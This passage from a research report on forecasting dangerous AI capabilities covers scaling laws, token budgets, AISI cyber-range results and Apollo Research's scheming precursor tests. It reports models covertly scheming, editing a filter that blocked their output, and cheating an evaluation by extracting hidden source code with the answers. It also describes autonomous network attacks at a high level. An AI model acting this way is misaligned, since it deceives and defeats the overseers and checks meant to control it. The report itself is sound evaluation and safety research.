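This result complicates the claim that outputs at the floor contain no information about timing. In the trap language, the head can form long before induction does, so the copying signal probably determines when the combined alarm goes off. If so, early behaviour predicted timing very well in one language but was useless for predicting it in the other.

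The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems. By the same calculation as for failed attempts, 10 blocked runs without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 26%. Howe counts 33 such runs across all the experiments, which lowers the limit to about 9%, though that limit applies only to similar blocked runs.

Howe's earlier experiments show how easily a warning sign can fail. They used 466 runs of networks that learn to generalise only after a long delay (grokking). On one group of blocked runs, no rule could keep false alarms to 5%, because the blocked networks showed more apparent progress than successful networks showed before onset. Another signal's apparent 34,200 steps of warning came mostly from detecting changes Howe had made to the training. Thresholds fitted in one domain did not work in the other.

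Public models provide some evidence that the previous-token head forms before the capability. It did so in checkpoints from three families of open models, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2. OLMo 2 had only the head after 1 billion training tokens and had both after 21 billion, so the head's lead could have been anywhere from very short to almost 20 billion tokens. Each family has too few comparable public runs to test forecasts for individual runs.

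### Chance differences between training runs

A forecast for one training run may not apply to another with the same settings. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports results for 200 models at each size on adding longer numbers than those they were trained on. The scores fell into two clusters. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size, although the most common score jumped. Some models succeeded at sizes where most still failed.

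A similar split appeared in a real language model. The researchers reset part of Qwen2.5-0.5B to random values 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, some stayed near zero because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. A model three times the size reached that level when questions made up 10% of the mixture.

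A developer that trains a single large model gets only one draw from such a distribution. If 30% of runs at a given size acquire a capability, that developer has a 70% chance of not seeing it, even though a competitor using the same recipe might. A warning that the capability was within reach would look like a false alarm 70% of the time. Training many small models could give an earlier warning, because even one success would show that the capability is possible at that size. However, this would cost far more than testing one model many times.

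Researchers disagree about how large these differences are. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a simple repetition task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, and the rest learned it at widely different times. All the models with 160 million parameters or more succeeded, and larger models learned earlier on average. By contrast, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten runs at each of the same five sizes and found that training followed very similar phases across seeds, with only two outlying runs.

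Both findings can be true because Baherwani and colleagues tested single prompts, while van der Wal and colleagues mostly averaged over whole benchmarks. Even when average scores were similar, agreement between two runs on individual answers was only about halfway between chance and perfect. A dangerous capability that depends on one particular skill may be closer to a single prompt than to a benchmark average. Larger models can vary too. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark scores differed greatly between runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when every run used the same data in the same order.

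Baherwani and colleagues also traced the improvement to a change in the model's attention. The probability of the right answer stayed very small until it suddenly jumped, at the same time as the model learned where to direct its attention. When they inserted the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it, they recovered most of the improvement. So the earlier model already had most of the other parts it needed. But the experiment can't serve as a forecast, because the patterns come from a model that has already succeeded.

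### What is missing for frontier models

Howe's method starts from a known mechanism. Researchers understood how induction heads work years before anyone used them in a forecast, but nobody has a comparable account of how a model plans an attack on a computer network. Such a skill may depend on many mechanisms, some of which the model also uses for harmless work. A precursor can then form because it is useful for something else and set off the alarm in models that never acquire the capability, as happened with the trap language.

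Fine-tuning doesn't require knowing the mechanism, so evaluators could try it sooner than methods that look inside the model. But Snell and colleagues warn that training on one task may work less well when an agent has to combine many skills. Their successful tests used short questions, and even the programming problems in APPS are much simpler than a long attack.

Developers also lack comparison runs. They usually train one model at the largest scale, without copies that differ only in their seed or copies in which the capability is deliberately blocked. Howe recommends building a library of blocked runs, for example by removing the training data that the capability requires. For a biological skill, a developer could leave out the relevant virology and check whether the alarm still goes off. Blocked runs would be expensive at full scale, and a smaller model might not form the precursor.

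The blocked runs gave Howe only the rate of false alarms. To predict a date from an alarm, Howe needed runs in which induction had arrived, and no such runs exist for a capability that every model still lacks. A developer could use the ratio from another capability, but the ratio for induction comes from small models, most with two layers, learning artificial languages.

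## Whether to extrapolate over compute, time or general ability

Every method so far gives a number for existing models, such as a success rate, an upper limit or a distance in logits. To make a forecast, an evaluator has to extrapolate that number over some quantity whose future is easier to predict. Researchers disagree about which quantity to use, but the main candidates are training compute, release date and a general ability score calculated from other benchmarks.

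The choice of what to extrapolate over can matter more than the precision of the measurement. Suppose the best model is 3 logits short of a 50% success rate on a dangerous task. Within one family of models, each tenfold increase in compute has added one logit, so reaching 50% would take a thousand times as much compute. If developers double their compute every nine months, that will take about seven and a half years. But the best available model has been gaining 1.5 logits a year, because developers have also improved their algorithms. On that trend, a model will reach 50% in two years.

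### What each choice assumes

A forecaster who extrapolates over compute assumes that developers will keep converting it into ability at the same rate. This is reasonable when one developer repeats the same recipe at a larger scale, as OpenAI did when it forecast GPT-4's coding results. Developers can also make the forecast before training starts because they know how much compute they plan to use, which outsiders usually have to guess.

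Release dates are public, and a trend over time includes every source of progress, from larger training runs to better data. But the forecaster has to assume that the combined pace will continue. A release date is also a poor guide to a particular model's abilities, since companies release small, weak models alongside their best ones.

With a general ability score, the forecaster does not need to know why models improved, but has to assume that success on the dangerous task depends on the same ability that the other benchmarks measure. The score must also be forecast, so in practice the forecaster predicts ability from compute or time, then predicts performance on the task from ability. A forecaster who doesn't need a date can skip the first step and name the ability level at which the capability should appear.

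### Observational scaling laws

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) worked out how to use ability in this way without training any models. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

The first step was principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then the one that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second gave more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Together, the three covered about 97% of the variation, so three numbers per model could replace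 its eight benchmark scores with little loss of information.

The second step links these components to compute. Within a family *f*, each component *S* rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute *C*:

*S* = θ_f log *C* + ν_f.

The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between families because some developers use better data or methods. The line accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the first component within each family that had a consistent recipe and known compute.

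In the third step, the three components predict the error rate on the target task through an S-shaped curve:

error = *h* / (1 + exp(−(α + β₁*S*₁ + β₂*S*₂ + β₃*S*₃))).

Here *h* is the highest possible error, which is below 1 if guessing earns some marks. The constants α and β are the same for every family, so models from different developers can contribute to one curve. Ruan and colleagues also express each model's ability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. A model trained efficiently with 10²² operations might match a Llama 2 model trained with 10²³.

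They tested the method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the first two, they fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model and predicted the other 30. For the two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter and removed a mathematics benchmark from the ability measure, because many of those 47 models could already do the arithmetic almost perfectly.

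The forecasts were accurate, and much better than forecasts from compute alone. In some cases, Ruan and colleagues could use models that did only slightly better than guessing to predict where performance would rise sharply. They published their fitted curves in May 2024, before some of the test models existed. The curves remained accurate for 20 models released by that September, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model in the fit. This is better evidence than most work on emergence provides, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to suit the new results.

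They also forecast the scores of agents on two collections of interactive tasks. They held out the best 10% of models, which were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and only GPT-4 on the other. The predictions were close, but with so few test cases, that could be luck. Programming scores had a large weight in both forecasts, which suggests that an evaluator concerned about cyberattacks should not rely on a plain average of all benchmarks.

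This method needs models that do at least "slightly better than guessing", and there are none for a capability at the floor. If every model scores zero, the data cannot determine α or β, just as they could not determine the slope in the Tobit examples. Even a few successes may leave the curve very uncertain. Suppose a model with an ability of 1 solves 1 task out of 100, and a model with an ability of 2 solves 3. An S-curve through those points reaches 50% at an ability of 5.1. If the weaker model had solved one more task, the curve would reach 50% at 10.4. Fitting dozens of models at once reduces this problem, but only if several of them have begun to succeed.

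### Forecasts for the start of 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They predicted benchmark scores from either compute or release date, and did so directly, through the first principal component, or through Elo. Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

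To backtest these six routes, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each route to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the fit and repeated the process. They scored only the predictions for frontier models, those that no earlier or smaller model had beaten. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
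|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best forecasting methods combine time with general ability. In a separate test that included weaker models, release date was the worst single predictor of a benchmark score, with an error of 14.6 points, compared with 6.8 for the principal component. Time is therefore a reasonable guide to how good the best model will be, but a poor one for any particular model.

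The differences in the table are uncertain because few models were on the frontier and some test periods covered only two months. Models already scored well above zero on all six benchmarks, which were question-and-answer or instruction-following tests, so the backtest does not show which route best predicts when models will first score above zero.

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast agents' scores in January 2026 by predicting Elo from date and scores from Elo. They chose Elo over the principal component because almost every leading model had an Elo rating. Their "low-elicitation" forecast was for a simple scaffold limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens, while the "high-elicitation" forecast also drew on the best results from public leaderboards.

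| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (capture-the-flag challenges) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; experts score 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The forecasts can be checked against public results on SWE-bench Verified. The best of the 166 runs in Bulut's data, which go up to September 2026, solved 79.2% of the tasks. The high-elicitation forecast was nearly 8 points too high, even though the data extend eight months past the forecast date. The low-elicitation forecast seems to have been too low. Bulut notes a reported score of 69.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, in the simple mini-swe-agent scaffold. This comparison is less certain because the run's task-by-task file is broken and the forecast was for a different scaffold.

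The two forecasts were 33 points apart, but the results differ by only about 10. This may be because newer models depend less on elaborate scaffolds, or because the curve's ceiling was too high. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that scores could rise to 100%, but 27 of the 500 tasks went unsolved in all 166 runs, and some of those may be impossible. They had expected their forecasts to be too low, because their method did not allow for models that spend more computation on reasoning.

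Their forecasts of when agents would reach a given score were much less precise. They expected the best agents to solve 90% of SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The interval for reaching expert level on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents were already scoring well above zero on these benchmarks when the researchers made the forecasts, so a forecast for a task with no successes would have to be even less precise.

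### The case against compute

Anthropic has since published evidence that training compute is a weak guide to frontier ability. Kaplan (2026) released the pre-training losses of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan attributed recent gains mainly to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run.

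If capabilities can improve without larger training runs, a forecaster who had predicted that a capability would appear at 10²⁷ operations could see it arrive without warning. Compute still matters, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A company's total research compute might therefore predict progress better than the size of one training run, but outsiders rarely know it. Training compute is also still useful for forecasting when a developer scales up a fixed recipe.

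Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes comparing models by pre-training loss instead. This is the measure that Du and colleagues and Snell and colleagues used for their onsets, and it has the advantage of reflecting better algorithms and data as well as more compute. Kaplan agrees that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but it leaves out the reinforcement learning that comes next. The following figures from 机器之心 show how much that can matter. The ability scores are from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

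| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales, so they can only be compared within a company. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A forecaster who extrapolated over loss would have expected a new capability to appear in GPT-4.5 before o3, but the ability scores suggest the opposite order.

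### The case against a fixed calendar trend

Extrapolating a trend over time fails when the pace of progress changes, and there is good evidence that the pace changed in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A forecaster who had extended the earlier line would have expected one year's progress at the new rate to take about seven years.

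Ability may not have sped up as much as loss. 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in the ability scores of OpenAI's models, but Anthropic's scores suggest some acceleration. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released eight months earlier. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rose by the same amount in the three months between August and November 2026. However, this comparison uses only four models and mixes released with unreleased ones.

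AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. If the pace did double, a two-year forecast made just before the change should have been one year.

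Release dates cause another problem, because companies use their models before they release them. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 6.9 points higher than its best public one. If the developer's own staff, or the model itself, could use a capability to cause harm, the danger starts before the release date being forecast.

### Spending per attempt

Extrapolating over compute, date or ability leaves out the budget of tokens, time or money that an evaluator allows for each attempt. A model's success rate on a task rises with that budget, so a test at one budget measures only one point on a curve. If that point is on the flat part near zero, a larger budget can make the success rate jump with no change to the model.

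Suppose a model can always complete a task if given enough tokens, but the number it needs varies from run to run, with a median of 4 million. Measured in doublings, the variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, so about two-thirds of runs need between 2 and 8 million tokens.

| Token budget per attempt | Success rate | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.1% | 99% |
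| 1 million | 2.3% | 79% |
| 2 million | 16% | 18% |
| 4 million | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 91% | under 0.001% |

An evaluator who makes ten attempts with 1 million tokens each will probably see no successes. A single attempt with 10 million tokens uses the same total and has a 91% chance of success. Ten failures put an upper limit of 26% on the success rate, but that limit applies only to attempts with 1 million tokens.

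Now suppose the next model needs half as many tokens. With the same budget of 1 million, it succeeds 16% of the time, so the evaluator will probably see the first successes and record an onset. But anyone willing to spend twice as much could already get that success rate from the older model. A fall in token prices would have the same effect, since users could buy more tokens for the same money.

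Real models show jumps of this kind on some benchmarks but not on others. McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget for FrontierMath's mathematics problems from the usual 1 million to 10 million. Scores rose by an average of 11.7 percentage points, but the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of software repairs, increasing the budget from 16 million tokens to 30 million raised scores by only 0.3 points.

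On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the largest budget of 50 million tokens. An evaluator cannot treat a score as the limit of a model's ability while it is still rising with the token budget. If the score levels off, the cause may be a limit on the number of turns or a poor scaffold rather than the model's ability.

A model's success depends on more than its token budget. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. On all six benchmarks where they checked, newer models had more tasks within reach. On four of the six, the newer models also used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. The example above covers only the reduction in tokens. On AISI's 32-step network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well before the budget ran out, apparently because it lacked the ability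 to go further.

Scores also depend on whether models get feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, letting models submit further answers raised scores by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right. An attacker usually finds out whether an exploit worked, so an evaluation without that feedback may understate the risk.

### Changes of scaffold

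A better scaffold can raise a score as much as a new model. Bulut cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified in which the same model's results differed by up to 30 percentage points between scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of the tasks with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

The choice of scaffold moved one forecast by 22 months. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to solve 90% of SWE-bench Verified in March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028 with low elicitation.

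However, an ordinary improvement in scaffolding would not raise most zero scores. The rise from 33% to 62.2% multiplies the odds of success by about 3.3. If the same factor applied to a task with a 1% success rate, the new rate would be about 3.3%, and ten attempts would probably still all fail. A scaffold is more likely to cause a score to jump from zero if it supplies something the agent lacked completely, such as a debugger or a way to remember earlier work.

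Forecasters can allow for typical scaffold effects when they have enough data. Bulut predicted SWE-bench scores for combinations of model and scaffold that were not in the fit, with an average error of 7.4 points. Averaging the same model's other runs did about as well, with an error of 7.2 points. But each score is an average over 500 tasks, and a scaffold could affect a single dangerous task very differently.

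The general ability score depends on elicitation. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in their public configurations. Part of any gap between the two companies' scores may therefore come from this difference in testing, and a forecaster who fitted one curve to both sets of scores would treat that part as a difference in ability.

### A result that would decide

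Compute, date and ability usually rise together, so most past data fit a trend in any of the three. The informative cases are models for which they don't rise together, such as a new model that used less compute than its predecessor but has a higher ability score. If that model succeeds at a task on which all earlier models scored zero, this is evidence for extrapolating over ability rather than compute.

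Evaluators could compare compute, time and general ability by choosing tasks that every current model fails and publishing when each measure predicts that models will start to succeed at each task. They would then test new models with the same scaffolds and range of budgets, so that a change in spending isn't mistaken for a change in ability. The predictions need to take the same form, such as which of the next ten models will be the first to succeed in half of its attempts.

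If general ability is the right variable to extrapolate over, two models with the same ability score should succeed equally often, even if one is a year newer or used ten times the compute. If the newer model does better, something the score doesn't measure is improving, perhaps because developers are training on similar tasks. Compute is the better choice if models first succeed at about the same compute even when their developers use very different algorithms.

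If compute, time and general ability were equally good predictors, any given one would have a 1 in 243 chance of predicting best on all of five independent tasks. But the same new model might be the first to solve all five if they were all cyber tasks, and they would then count as little more than one result. The set should therefore include different kinds of capability that first appeared across several generations of models.

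In the existing backtests, general ability works better for predicting which model will succeed, and time works better for predicting when such a model will exist. A forecaster can make these two predictions separately by publishing the ability level at which they expect models to start succeeding, and revising only the date if progress speeds up.

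## How much warning evaluators have had in practice

Most published lead times come from public benchmarks or small models learning artificial languages. There are fewer test cases for dangerous capabilities, because each requires a harmful task that models once failed and later completed. The best-documented cases come from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent must attack from start to finish without human help.

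### Partial credit on The Last Ones

The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. According to The Decoder, the agent starts with no credentials and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and reach a protected database. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished in ten attempts.

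AISI's later paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 and stalled around step 11. That puts Opus 4.5 at roughly 11 steps and extends the series back to November 2025. Partial credit therefore showed one model a third of the way through the attack four to five months before the first full solution, and another halfway through about two months before.

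These scores would have been a useful warning only to a forecaster who did not rely on the average. The average rose by about five steps between November and February. At that pace, the remaining 16 steps would have taken almost ten months, until the end of 2026. But the first full solution came in April, when the average was only 22 steps.

It works better to convert the average number of steps into a success rate. Suppose each attempt ends at the first step the agent fails, and the agent passes every step with the same probability *p*. It then completes *p*(1 − *p*^32)/(1 − *p*) steps on average and finishes the attack with probability *p*^32. Working backwards from the averages gives:

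| Model | Release | Average steps | Implied chance of finishing | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 11 | 8% | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |

A forecaster who did this calculation in February would have expected a full solution from the current model or the next one. The implied rates are probably somewhat too high. At 22%, Opus 4.6 would have had a 91% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts, but it never did. The later steps may be harder than the earlier ones, and real agents keep retrying a failed step until their tokens run out. On a task with one impossible step, the same calculation would give a false alarm for every new model.

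Models also became able to finish the attack more abruptly than the average suggests. Mythos Preview's three full solutions account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in ten attempts, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of the rise in the average from 16 to 22 came from the full solutions.

Simpler exercises gave earlier signs. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. The first expert-level successes came up to a year before the first complete attack on The Last Ones. But each capture-the-flag task tests one skill in isolation, and evaluators could not tell from the 2025 results how long models would take to chain the skills together.

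### A zero with the wrong cause

Mythos Preview at first failed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The range was meant to test whether a model could attack operational technology, the equipment that runs physical machinery, but Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

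The zero was therefore almost no evidence about the skill the range was built to measure. AISI could have learned more by starting the agent from a prepared state beyond the IT sections, as in the milestone method. If the agent had then passed the industrial steps, the evaluators would have known that it lacked only the ordinary network skills needed for a full solution, and those skills were improving quickly on The Last Ones.

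The full solution came without a new model release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A forecaster who measured lead time in model generations would have recorded none. A company that tests only the first version of each model would still have had a score of zero on record when a more capable version already existed.

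### The range that fell on first use

AISI built Zero Energy to last longer than earlier ranges. It simulates the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI developed it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in those ranges, the designers planted no weak route for models to find, so an agent had to discover its own way in.

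AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models, which AISI tested with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

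OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The success rate on Zero Energy went from zero to nearly 100% between these models, released about two months apart.

Nobody had a series of zeros on Zero Energy from which to forecast that models would solve it. AISI started building harder ranges after its April results and spent five months on this one, so it was probably not ready before September. Models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved for a lot longer. The older model's zero helps show in hindsight when the capability appeared, but it gave no advance warning.

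An earlier score of zero might not have helped much anyway. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all twelve attempts before Astra existed, the 95% upper limit on its success rate would have been 22%. Allowing for a tenfold gain in the odds of success, the limit for the next model would have been 74%, so an evaluator could not have ruled out that it would succeed in most attempts.

Partial progress in the failed runs might have been more informative, but Thesis9 reports only that GPT-5.6 Sol failed, not how far it got. Partial credit is also harder to define on Zero Energy, where an agent may take a route that nobody foresaw, than on The Last Ones, where the designers planned a route with 32 steps. Evaluators could still count the machines or accounts that an agent takes over, provided they chose these measures beforehand.

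GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero, but AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so a limit of 42 hours would have turned about half of its successes into failures. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. A limit of one day per run would therefore have made GPT-6.2 Astra look like a much larger advance over GPT-6 Astra than it was.

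A misconfiguration also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. If all three models had this advantage, it cannot explain why only the two Astra models succeeded. It does mean that AISI observed the onset of the ability to take over a network from the inside, and learned little about getting in from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

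### Signs before Zero Energy fell

Other tests had given some reason to expect a jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found several zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about, in widely used software and mobile devices. AISI was struck that the Astra models did original security research on Zero Energy, forming hypotheses and building their own tools. Irregular had seen GPT-5.6 Sol make original discoveries before any model had solved the range.

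Tests of individual skills were less helpful because GPT-5.6 Sol was already close to the top score on some of them. Irregular found that it succeeded 94% of the time on simulated network attacks and 85% of the time on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 100% on both for GPT-6 Astra. Gains that look small on these tests can matter a great deal in an attack with dozens of steps. On evading detection, Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team of defenders watching, so a model with mediocre evasion skills could still succeed.

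Whether a dangerous capability has now arrived depends on the definition. One way a model can qualify for OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating is by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks its results support this rating for both Astra models. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real products and concluded that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. A prediction that models would begin to succeed in attacks on "hardened targets" could therefore be judged correct based on AISI's results or a false alarm based on Irregular's.

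### Trends that were too slow

AISI also tracks cyber ability with a time horizon like METR's, but at an 80% success rate. It allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that old and new models are comparable. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

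A capability three doublings away would arrive in 24 months under the first estimate and 14 months under the second. Forecasters who had planned around the November estimate therefore lost ten months of expected preparation time when it was revised three months later. Even the revised estimate looked too slow once the next models arrived.

The horizon would have forecast The Last Ones particularly poorly. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released around September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching 20 hours would have taken 6.2 doublings, or a little over four years at the November rate and about two and a half years at the February rate. Mythos Preview completed the attack about seven months after Sonnet 4.5's release.

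Much of that error comes from a difference in standards. Mythos Preview succeeded in 30% of its attempts rather than 80%, and each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 was also not the best model of its time at cyber tasks. AISI says that its curve is not a prediction. But a government that wants to know when the first damaging attack becomes possible needs a forecast that assumes a large budget and a modest success rate, which a horizon designed for comparing models does not provide.

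The trend is now hard to extend because the tests have become too easy. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit. Perfect scores, like zeros, are censored observations, so AISI can say that the newest models have long horizons but not precisely how long.

Leaving out any single model moved the earlier estimate of the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate was close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software tasks, but both trends described the same period of progress, so their agreement did not make either a reliable forecast. More recently, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained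 the expected answer.

According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026 and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing. All the published revisions went in the same direction. If forecasters had simply been uncertain about a steady trend, some revisions should have lengthened the doubling time.

### A test of precursors for scheming

Outside computer security, the most direct test of an early-warning method comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for deception. It studied scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that conflict with those of its developers or users. By May 2024, it had built tests of whether a model can reason about itself and keep track of what someone else knows, two abilities that Apollo expected scheming to require. In December 2024, it published tests of scheming itself. It could then check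 whether the earlier tests would have given warning of the later results.

In one precursor task, the model had to write an email containing a word that a filter blocked. To succeed, it had to notice that something was altering its output, then remove the word from the filter's list. In another, it had to order items for a party without revealing a baby's gender to the user, which meant deleting two emails. Each task had easy, medium and hard versions, with more hints in the easier ones.

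Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) describes results for 22 models, which attempted each test 100 times. Precursor scores had a correlation of 0.816 with a measure of general capability, which accounted for about 67% of their variation. For scheming scores, the correlation was only 0.412 (17% of the variation) and not statistically significant. The precursors therefore measured something that improved with general capability, while scheming depended largely on something else.

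Apollo Research then tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each level of difficulty. A useful pair would support a statement such as "no model that scores below 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming". Some pairs had few misses, but often for trivial reasons. For example, a pair with a scheming threshold of 0.85 has few misses because hardly any model scores that high. Many of the more useful pairs missed models that schemed, and some also raised false alarms. Precursor scores also predicted scheming scores poorly in straight-line fits, even though Apollo Research could look for the best-fitting combinations after seeing the results.

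The easy precursor tests predicted somewhat better than the hard ones, which were neutral or misleading. Each hard test tended to depend on one unusual insight. For example, without a hint, even very capable models often scored zero because they did not check whether a filter was changing their words. Models could therefore fail a hard test and still succeed at the task it was supposed to precede. If evaluators make a precursor test demanding so that it avoids false alarms, models may not pass it until after they can already do the task.

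This is evidence against one set of tests more than against precursors in general. Apollo Research acknowledges that its scheming tests measure a mix of what a model can do and what it is inclined to do, and a test of ability cannot be expected to predict inclination. The study also compared scores across models instead of measuring how many months passed between a precursor and the capability. Even so, the professional evaluators who designed the precursors for this purpose concluded that the precursors were clearly not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions. They recommended testing the dangerous capability directly wherever possible.

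### Expert forecasts of biological risk

In biology, evaluators have relied more on expert judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict future events, surveyed biology experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting. It asked for the annual risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe, meaning more than 100,000 deaths or over $1 trillion in damage. It then asked how that risk would change if AI models reached certain capabilities. The essay *AI and Biological Risk* gives the median answers:

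| Condition | Biology experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No added condition | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| AI matches a top expert team on a virology test | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| AI substantially helps non-experts in laboratory and planning trials | 2.3% | 3% |

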